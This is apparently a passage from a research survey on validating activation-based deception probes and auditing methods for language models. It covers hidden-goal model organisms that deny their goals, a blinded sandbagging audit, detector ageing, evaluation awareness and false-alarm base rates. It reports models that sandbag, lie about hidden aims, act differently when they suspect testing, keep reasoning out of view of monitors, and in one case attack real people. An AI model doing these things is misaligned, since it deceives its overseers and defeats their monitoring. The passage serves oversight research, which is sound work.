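Hollinsworth and colleagues' two model organisms give identical denials, but one is lying and the other is telling the truth, so comparing them tests what a probe can add to a text monitor. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.995 and flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

Differences between the two models might explain this result, though the wording of the denials can't. The two organisms have different weights, so one could produce higher probe scores whether or not it is lying. Lin and colleagues' text classifiers failed in a similar way when they learned which model had written a passage. A suitable control would compare probe scores on the two organisms' denials of a goal that neither has.

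The Bird Labs organism avoids most of this problem because it can produce both a false denial and a true one. The last line of its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or free customer. It recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors from enterprise customers, and never did so for free customers. It denies having the goal in both cases.

At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal with the enterprise line in the prompt and 2% with the free line. The weights were the same, so the difference came from that one line. The probe can't have been reacting to the word "enterprise" alone, because it gave low scores to the organism's honest denials of other goals under the same line. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison of two organisms that the score depends on something like the model's current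 belief.

Still, the probe ranked the free-tier denials of the Bird Labs goal above honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.745. If the free-tier denials are true, a probe that responded only to lies would score 0.5. The actual probe may partly respond to a topic that appeared often in the model's training, or some trace of the belief may remain in the model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier line activates a persona that does not believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would get a sincere denial, and even a perfect lie detector would raise no alarm, although the same model would mislead enterprise customers. This is a sampling bias in the auditor's choice of conversations, so a better threshold or a larger probe would not correct it. The researchers deliberately trained this model to behave normally with free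 customers, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it would be.

### A blinded audit of sandbagging

In all these tests, the people running the detectors knew which models were deceptive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors who didn't know. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on some tests than they could. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

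The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It had another 80 person-hours for a second phase, in which it could also fine-tune the models. It could not compare the suspect models with one another, but it had a small model it knew to be harmless. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model, and present understandable evidence for every accusation.

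| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase | Deception probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% | Clearly raised scores |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% | No usable signal |
| Baobab | Harmless, odd habits | 92% | 92% | False alarms |
| Maple | Harmless, odd habits | 91% | 49% | Raised scores from a poor baseline |
| Yew | Harmless, small model | 95% | 95% | No signal as strong as Cedar's |

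The percentages are the blue team's overall probabilities of sandbagging. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Random guessing would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase score is weak evidence that the methods were worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues say the sample is too small to estimate detection rates. They also suspect that the rules for winning led the blue team to exaggerate its probabilities.

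The probes, trained in much the same way as the Goldowsky-Dill probe, were arguably the best method in the first phase. Their scores on Cedar were high across many tests and at both layers the team examined. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores fell when they gave Cedar the password that restored its full ability. The difference remained when they controlled for whether each answer was right, so the probes were not just detecting wrong answers. The exception was noughts and crosses, where the scores were higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

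But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. It had tested them on held-out data from the training recipe, and had also prompted models to sandbag and checked whether the scores rose. The scores did not rise on Oak, so the team rightly disregarded that probe. This second test could identify a broken probe, but passing it gave the team little confidence that a probe worked. Good scores on held-out prompted lies also did not show whether the probes would work on the models being audited.

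The choice of baseline affected how suspicious Maple looked. The blue team compared each model's test scores with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations written by other authors. Maple's test scores looked high by comparison, which made the team more suspicious of it. The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used the larger and more varied Alpaca data. However, they chose that baseline after learning which models were harmless, which risks what the checklist calls data snooping. They warn that success after unblinding is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

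Probes that the researchers later trained on prompted sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Cooney and colleagues also asked Cedar and Oak whether they had been trained to underperform on certain evaluations. Both said yes, but so did the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B from which the red team had made them, so the answers could not show which models had been trained this way.

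Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was the most effective method overall. It restored the sandbaggers' performance on the tests where they had held back, which is how the team caught Cedar. It also raised the harmless Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes probes as useful but fragile and easily confused.

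### Choosing the opponent

The auditing game's results also depended heavily on the opponent, which shows why Arp and colleagues' checklist includes inappropriate threat models. In an earlier trial game, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team, using only transcripts and prompts, caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless models. When the red team was trying to win, the blue team used similar methods but accused all three harmless models and cleared a sandbagger.

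Most evidence for deception probes comes from models that were not trained to evade them. The sleeper agents learned to misbehave, and the hidden-goal organisms learned both to misbehave and to deny it. The auditing game's red team could add habits it expected to mislead probes, but the rules barred it from training models against detectors that read activations. Taylor and colleagues meant this rule to represent a developer who keeps such detectors out of training. Their results are relevant to that developer, but they are a poor guide for one who rewards a model for passing a probe and then audits it with the same probe.

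Detectors that read activations can become less reliable when someone trains a model to defeat them. Using a lie detector in training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

A threat model can also be too severe for the claim being tested. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that came to sandbag on its own might have to reason about when and how to do it, which would give auditors more to find. A probe that fails to catch Cedar or Oak might therefore still catch a model that became deceptive by accident.

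Cooney and colleagues argue that the strong hope, a confident claim about a model's beliefs, requires an evaluation that puts at least as much pressure on the detector as the model's real training and deployment do. Red teams have far less computing power and data than the developers of leading models, so their tests may make lies look easier to detect than they are. Training directly against the detector might partly make up for this, but Cooney and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can substitute for scale.

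## Results over time and outside the test setting

The tests described so far evaluate a probe on models and lies from roughly the same period as its training data. An operator would use the probe later, on newer models that may lie in new ways. Malware researchers have measured how much a detector's performance can drop over such a gap, and how easily a test that ignores the chronological order of the data can hide the drop.

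### Android apps in order of date

Published F1 scores for Android malware detectors reach 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) suspected that many such scores depended on temporal leakage, where a detector trains on data from later than the test period. They collected 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and re-ran two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on different splits of the data. MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others.

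| Split | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all periods mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training set. Most of the drop in performance came from missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN's precision averaged 0.75 but its recall only 0.48, and MaMaDroid's recall averaged 0.20.

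Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair experiment:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for.
- The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in use.

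They also proposed a measure called area under time, which summarises performance over N test periods in one number. If f(xₖ) is the score in period k, then

AUT(f, N) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ₌₁ᴺ⁻¹ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)]/2.

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, and their mean is about 0.62. A detector with the same scores in reverse order would also get 0.62, as would one that stayed at 0.62 throughout. This mean is convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator also needs the monthly scores.

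Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 259,230 apps and five years, in a longer paper also called *TESSERACT*. They compared DREBIN with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. With periods mixed at random, the two had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. After training on 2014 alone, their area under time for each later year was:

| Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
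| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the original study, the neural network held up better over time than DREBIN, scoring 0.64 over two years against DREBIN's 0.58. That advantage disappeared over four years, so even a properly ordered test supports claims only about the length of time it covers.

Retraining helped a great deal. In the version that takes the least work, someone labels the 1% of each month's apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence and adds them to the training data.

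| Retraining each month | Labels needed over four years | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| On 1% of new apps | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| On 25% of new apps | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| On all new apps | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% gave nearly half the benefit of labelling everything. The full version needs about 138 labels a day, but Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can manage only 80.

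Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files aged better. The Windows detector averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and the PDF detector stayed near 0.97, though its test lasted only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and PDF malware changes more slowly than Android malware. The Android figures therefore show how badly a detector can age, but they can't be used to predict how fast a deception probe will age.

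### What ageing means for a probe

Only one date matters for an app, but at least three matter for an example in a probe test: when someone devised the scenario, when a model wrote the reply, and when the developer released the version of the model whose activations the probe reads. Each date corresponds to a different way a probe can become outdated.

The most obvious change is that developers fine-tune or replace the model, which may move the direction that separated lies from honest replies. Malware scanners don't have this problem, because their features mean the same thing on any computer.

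New kinds of deception can also appear, much as new malware families do. The earlier tests on kinds of lie left out of training give the best available estimate of how much worse probes would perform on new kinds. They may underestimate the drop, since researchers could hold out only kinds they already knew about.

The third problem is that published test scenarios can enter the training data of later models, which might then recognise them. The insider trading scenario and MASK are both public, along with papers explaining what they test. This differs from ordinary data snooping, in which the detector, rather than the model being tested, gets information about the test. A model that recognised a scenario might answer honestly or, as Cooney and colleagues suggested, lie conspicuously. No study appears to have measured how often models recognise deception scenarios from their training data,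 or how this affects probes.

### Probes carried over to a later model

The direct way to test whether a probe ages is to train it on one version of a model and apply it, unchanged, to a later version. No published study appears to have done this with a deception probe, and the nearest evidence comes from probes for other properties.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* provides the clearest numbers, for probes that detect harmful requests. The study trained a probe on each of four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, then applied it to two successors of that model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompt types from the training collection and by −0.015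 to +0.053 on an independent set.

If a 35° rotation were the only change, the probe would keep cos 35°, or about 82%, of the separation between the two classes. Across the four reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. When two classes start far apart, losing a tenth of the gap hardly affects their ranking. Deception probes often start with much less separation, so the same rotation might harm their rankings more.

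The same study also provides some evidence from sleeper agents. Anthropic's researchers found that their probe directions worked across agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not across base models. However, the agents were parallel variants rather than successive versions.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) froze its safety probes for two Qwen models and then fine-tuned the models on examples of refusals. Probes trained on the same model lost more AUROC than probes transferred from another model, which changed by only about one point. The transferred probes use a text's similarity to a set of reference texts, which may make them less sensitive to small changes in the model's weights.

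*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) followed models through their initial training, using probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. A probe's design can therefore affect both its initial score and how well it keeps working as the model trains further.

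If a probe fails on a new model, a developer may be able to convert it for that model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) used unlabelled text to map probes between models and tested 30 pairs of models. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between the two class averages, transferred best. Methods that matched the two models' activations more closely did not transfer probes better, so a converted probe still needs its own validation.

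All these studies mainly report AUROC, which would not change if every score rose by the same amount. A fixed threshold could become useless after such a shift, as the Apollo probe's nearly did on the fine-tuned organisms.

### A time-ordered test for probes

The three conditions for malware translate fairly directly to probes, though the translation below is an inference and not an established protocol.

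To test a detector over time, researchers would choose a date and freeze every part of the detector: the weights, layer, rule for combining tokens, follow-up question, threshold and any averages used to rescale activations. All data used to train or tune it would have to be older than that date, and the test scenarios and model versions would have to be newer. The scenarios should also be newer than the tested model's training data, or have stayed private. Malware tests don't need this extra condition, because apps aren't trained on text that might describe the test.

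Second, the honest and deceptive replies in each test period should come from the same model version and from scenarios of the same age. If the honest replies were old everyday requests and the lies came from recent agent tests, a probe could separate them by period or format. Calibration data need the same care, since Alpaca, for example, appeared years before the agents that some of these probes now monitor.

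Third, the share of lies in each period should match the share expected in use. Nobody knows that share, so researchers would have to report results for a range of values.

The test should also separate the possible causes of a decline. Researchers could run the frozen probe on old and new scenarios with both the old and the new model. Here is an invented set of AUROCs:

| | Old scenarios | New scenarios |
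|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| New model | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The new scenarios lowered the probe's score by 0.08 on the old model, and the new model lowered it by 0.03 on the old scenarios. Together they lowered it by 0.23, much more than the sum of the two, so testing each change separately would have given false reassurance. Training a fresh probe on the new model with the old training transcripts would help explain the result. If the fresh probe scored 0.85 on the new scenarios, the frozen probe was out of date and retraining would fix most of the problem. If it scored 0.70, as the frozen probe did, the training data probably lack something needed to detect the new lies.

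With several successive versions of a model, researchers could calculate the area under time using releases instead of months. If the score is AUROC, an area of 0.5 means no signal. They should also report the true-positive and false-positive rates at the frozen threshold for each release.

Retraining a probe may be easier than retraining a malware detector, because labelled transcripts such as those in FIBS can be reused for each new model. The harder part is producing new lies to test the probe on. Labelling only the most uncertain cases, which saves work in malware detection, is also difficult for probes, because researchers often can't tell whether those replies are truthful either.

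### Production probes for Gemini

Real use differs from a test in more than time, and almost all the evidence for deception probes still comes from lab-only evaluation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes built for a commercial product. Its probes target misuse rather than deception, scoring whether a user is asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is much easier to label than deception because nobody has to decide what the model believes.

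The main difficulty was prompt length. Most probes were trained on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long test prompts contained code from whole software projects, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack prompts also had a harmful request hidden in or around the code.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
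|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Best design from an automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores over a long prompt explains the result in the first row. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 0.001 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up and outweigh the few relevant ones.

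Using the highest score instead of the average makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. MultiMax probes have several scoring units, or heads, and add up the highest token score from each. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a single odd token has less effect and a short harmful passage still stands out.

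The usual method for deception probes also averages over a whole reply, so a single false sentence in an agent's long report could be averaged out. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this by questioning the agent after each step.

Kramár and colleagues took unusual care with their test data. They used different kinds of data to choose thresholds and to run the final test, and some of their harmless prompts were real user traffic with personal information removed. When choosing a threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. However, experts or language models wrote the attacks, so only the harmless prompts included real traffic. They also chose the rolling-window probe partly based on its test results, which may have inflated its score slightly.

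The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both (14% and 21%) but more of the known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards). No classifier was best on every kind of data. Using a probe and passing only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

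These results informed the probes that Google put into production, so probes can be practical at scale. But those probes examine only what users write. Any lie by the model would be in its own output, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes on that output to future work.

### Models that suspect a test

A more realistic test set cannot fully solve the problem if the model notices that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That does not mean the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result.

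Anthropic's own measure relates more directly to behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator using interpretability tools, followed by a judge, found test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

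Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour in other models became more common when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less common when researchers increased it. If this holds generally, models lie less in tests than they would in the same situations in use. Test awareness may also explain some apparent improvements. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or test awareness was responsible.

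The immediate problem for a probe is sampling bias. Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of the lies used for validation, and the probe catches 90% of those lies and 40% of the rest. Its overall true-positive rate is then 88%. If the model suspected a test in only 10% of its lies in deployment, the same probe would catch 45% of them. These catch rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. Researchers could at least report results for the two groups separately, though 1,000 validation lies would include only 40 in which the model didn't suspect a test.

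Probes for evaluation awareness often detect the format of a prompt instead of awareness, so using one to sort the replies, as Devbunova's work suggests, would require the same scrutiny as the deception probe. The model's written reasoning can't replace such a probe either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

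Researchers with access to a model's internals can also reduce its awareness of being tested by altering its activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access. However, this method would also change the activations that the probe reads. Researchers would have to make the same change while the model gives honest replies and check that the probe does not start flagging those too.

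AISI's other findings affect the labels used in probe tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Several of the probe tests described earlier use written reasoning as proof that a model meant to lie. If models need to write down less of their reasoning, that method will miss more lies, and the ones it still finds will be less typical.

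A model can also suspect a test when there is none. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its assigned task. In simulated replications, it frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Lies told under suspicion of a test are therefore still worth detecting, because they may also occur in real use.

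Malware analysts run suspect programs in isolated environments, and for decades some malicious programs have behaved harmlessly when they detect signs of observation. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares this with AI agents under evaluation. Malware hides because an author who intends harm programs it to, but an AI agent needs no such author, because it could work out from the content of a task whether its actions have real consequences, and training might reward it for appearing safe.

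They recommend running the same task in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. For a probe, that would mean the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate across the versions. They also suggest giving agents realistic tools while blocking irreversible actions, then comparing the results with those of standard tests. Finally, they suggest repeating audits at unpredictable times after deployment. Probe researchers could adopt all of this, but the repeated audits are the hardest step. They can show that a probe's scores have changed, but without confirmed lies from real use, they can't show how many lies the probe missed.

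## False alarms at realistic base rates

In real use, false alarms are easier to count than missed lies because almost all ordinary traffic is presumably honest. False alarms can also make a detector unusable when the events it is meant to detect are rare.

Axelsson imagined a computer network with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day would each leave traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records would be intrusive. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the other records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of them, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

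### A million transcripts

The same arithmetic applies to a deception probe. Let π be the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Of all transcripts, a share πt are deceptive and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f are honest and flagged. By Bayes' rule,

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose an operator has a million transcripts, 10 of them deceptive, and a probe with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average the probe flags 9.5 of the deceptive transcripts and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so precision is roughly 0.1%. Catching all 10 would barely raise the precision. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

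An alarm from this probe is still informative. Bayes' rule can also be written as

odds after an alarm = odds before × t/f,

and here t/f is 95. The odds of deception start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 1,050. If checking a transcript takes five minutes, someone reading at random would need about 8,300 hours to find each lie, while someone reading only flagged transcripts would need about 88. That is a large saving, provided the reader can recognise a lie in the text, which is often impossible when a model denies a hidden goal.

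It also assumes that people keep reading carefully. Nobody had studied this in computer security, so Axelsson turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

The figure of ten in a million is an assumption, as Axelsson's base rate was. No published study appears to have measured how often models deceive people in ordinary use, and counting alarms would not reveal it. The ten lies would add only nine alarms to the roughly 10,000 that the probe would raise without any lies, and that larger number would typically vary by about 100 either way by chance.

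The rate also depends on what counts as deception. Knowing falsehoods may be common when people ask some Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects, while plans to mislead a developer could be rarer than one in a million. This is the precision of a probe with a true-positive rate of 95% at several base rates:

| Deceptive transcripts | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
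| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 49% |

### How much honest data a low rate requires

If a probe's false-positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent honest transcripts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

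To support a claimed false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers therefore need to test the probe on about 300,000 honest transcripts and get no false alarms. The probe's true rate would have to be lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, it would pass only 5% of the time, and with a rate ten times lower, it would pass 74% of the time.

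The sets of honest text that researchers have used are much smaller. One of the larger sets comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested Anthropic's misuse filters on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The filters added refusals in 0.38% of them, or about 19, so the set was large enough for that test, but it would be far too small to establish a rate of 1 in 100,000. The table gives the best result each set could support, assuming no false alarms and independent examples.

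| Honest examples | Number | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | False alarms per million at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill role-playing test | 84 | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill sandbagging test | 512 | 0.6% | 5,800 |
| Liars' Bench knowledge denials, Llama | 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Claude.ai conversations | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| Honest half of FIBS, if held out of training | 81,508 | 0.004% | 37 |
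| Needed for 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose 300,000 transcripts come from 3,000 prompts with 100 replies each, and the correlation between false alarms on replies to the same prompt is 0.1. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 27,500 independent transcripts, which supports a bound of only about 1 in 9,000.

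The variety of honest transcripts in a test set matters as much as their number. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 ordinary transcripts but 1% of harmless fiction and role-play, which probes of this type often flag. If fiction and role-play make up 1% of honest traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises to about 1 in 9,000, but a test set without them would not reveal the increase. In the example of a million transcripts, precision falls from 49% to 8%.

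Anthropic's later work on misuse filters shows how much the choice of honest text can matter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The paper also reports that, at the same WildChat rate, a linear probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifier models did.

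Axelsson suspected a similar problem in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on new attacks, but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson guessed that the evaluators had changed the attacks between training and testing but left the background traffic much the same, so they had never tested the detectors on unfamiliar kinds of harmless activity. Measuring false positives separately on several kinds of harmless text, as Kramár and colleagues did for the Gemini probes, would help expose this problem.

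A developer with millions of users can easily collect 300,000 real transcripts, but at the assumed base rate about three of them would be deceptive. A perfect probe would flag those three and therefore fail a test that allowed no alarms. Someone would have to review each flag and decide whether the model had lied, so even measuring the false-positive rate requires labels that are hard to establish.

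### Measures that expose false alarms

Balanced test sets hide the problem because honest cases make up far too small a share of them. With equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the probe in the example has 99% precision and 97% accuracy, using the same weights and threshold as before.

AUROC hides it for a different reason. It averages performance over every possible false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and an operator who can tolerate only 1 in 100,000 cares about a tiny part of that range. Two invented probes show how misleading the average can be:

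- Probe A scores every lie above 99% of honest replies, but the other 1% of honest replies score above every lie. Its AUROC is 0.99.
- Probe B scores 60% of lies above every honest reply and cannot distinguish the other 40% from honest replies at all. Its AUROC is 0.80.

Probe A has to raise 10,000 false alarms to catch even one of the ten lies in the million transcripts, while Probe B can catch six without raising any. Axelsson plotted detection rates against false-alarm rates and, for the best detectors, ended the false-alarm axis at 1 in 10,000 because the relevant part of the curve would have been invisible at full scale.

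The most useful figure is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate the operator could tolerate, with the threshold chosen on separate data. Researchers should report the number of honest transcripts and the number flagged, along with the percentage, so that readers can calculate an upper bound on the false-positive rate. They can then report precision for a range of base rates. Axelsson recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions an operator expects to catch. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% means more than 1,000 false alarms for each lie caught, a ratio that is harder to overlook than the percentage.

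False alarm rates also need a stated unit. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their agent thresholds so that a probe flags 1% of harmless steps. If errors were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Axelsson treated every ten log records as one event and acknowledged that this avoided a real difficulty, because it is often unclear how much data a detector should receive before a miss can be counted.

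### Adding a second check

An operator does not have to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that in network security, acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond. An operator could also send each flagged transcript to a second detector.

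Suppose the second detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the probe's. It would also flag about 8.6 of the 9.5 lies the probe caught, but only 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, raising precision from 0.1% to about 8%. A third independent detector with the same error rates would raise it to 88%.

Real detectors often make the same mistakes. If a probe and a language-model judge both treat fiction as lying, the second check will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. When both detectors have a false-positive rate f, and the correlation between their false alarms is r, the second detector confirms a share

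f + r(1 − f)

of the first one's false alarms. Even a weak correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation between false alarms | Share confirmed by the second check | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 1,090 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 30.7% | 3,070 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 5,050 | 0.2% |

The table assumes that the second check still confirms 90% of the lies. Lies that the probe catches may also be easier for the second check to catch, but this would add at most one confirmed lie.

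A second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for pairing a probe with a model that reads text. The scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. They chose the weights for each combination on the test set, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference. However, they measured the correlations on jailbreak attempts, while the table depends on the correlation between false alarms on honest traffic, which could be higher.

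### Auditing a whole model

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim can pool the results of many conversations. The relevant base rate is then the share of models with such an aim, which could be much higher than the share of deceptive transcripts.

Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions and the probe has the same error rates as before. An honest model would trigger about 10 alarms, and a model that lied in answer to 50 of the questions would trigger about 57. If the auditor flags any model that triggers 25 or more alarms, an honest model would be flagged less than once in 20,000 audits, and the deceptive model would almost always be flagged. A probe with 0.1% precision on ordinary traffic could therefore be very accurate in an audit. But the auditor has to find questions that make the model lie often, because pooling a million ordinary transcripts would add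 only the nine alarms calculated earlier.

This calculation also assumes that the false-positive rate is 1% for the model and questions in the audit. Questions about a model's own behaviour might raise its scores even if it is honest. If the probe then flagged 6% of its answers, the honest model would trigger 60 alarms and look slightly worse than the liar. Asking more questions would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Thresholds set on Alpaca have already proved unreliable for questions about a model's own behaviour.

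Measuring how often an audit accuses honest models requires testing it on many of them, because extra transcripts from one model do not count as extra models. The blinded sandbagging audit described earlier included three harmless models. Even if the auditors had accused none of them, the 95% upper bound on the false-accusation rate would have been 63%. Getting that bound below 10% would take 29 harmless models and no false accusations.

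If researchers did establish good error rates for whole models, the results could be valuable. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten models has a hidden aim, and that an audit flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 68% of the flagged models would have a hidden aim, and a clean result would lower the probability of one from 10% to 0.6%. The strong hope requires claims of this type.

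### False alarms in production

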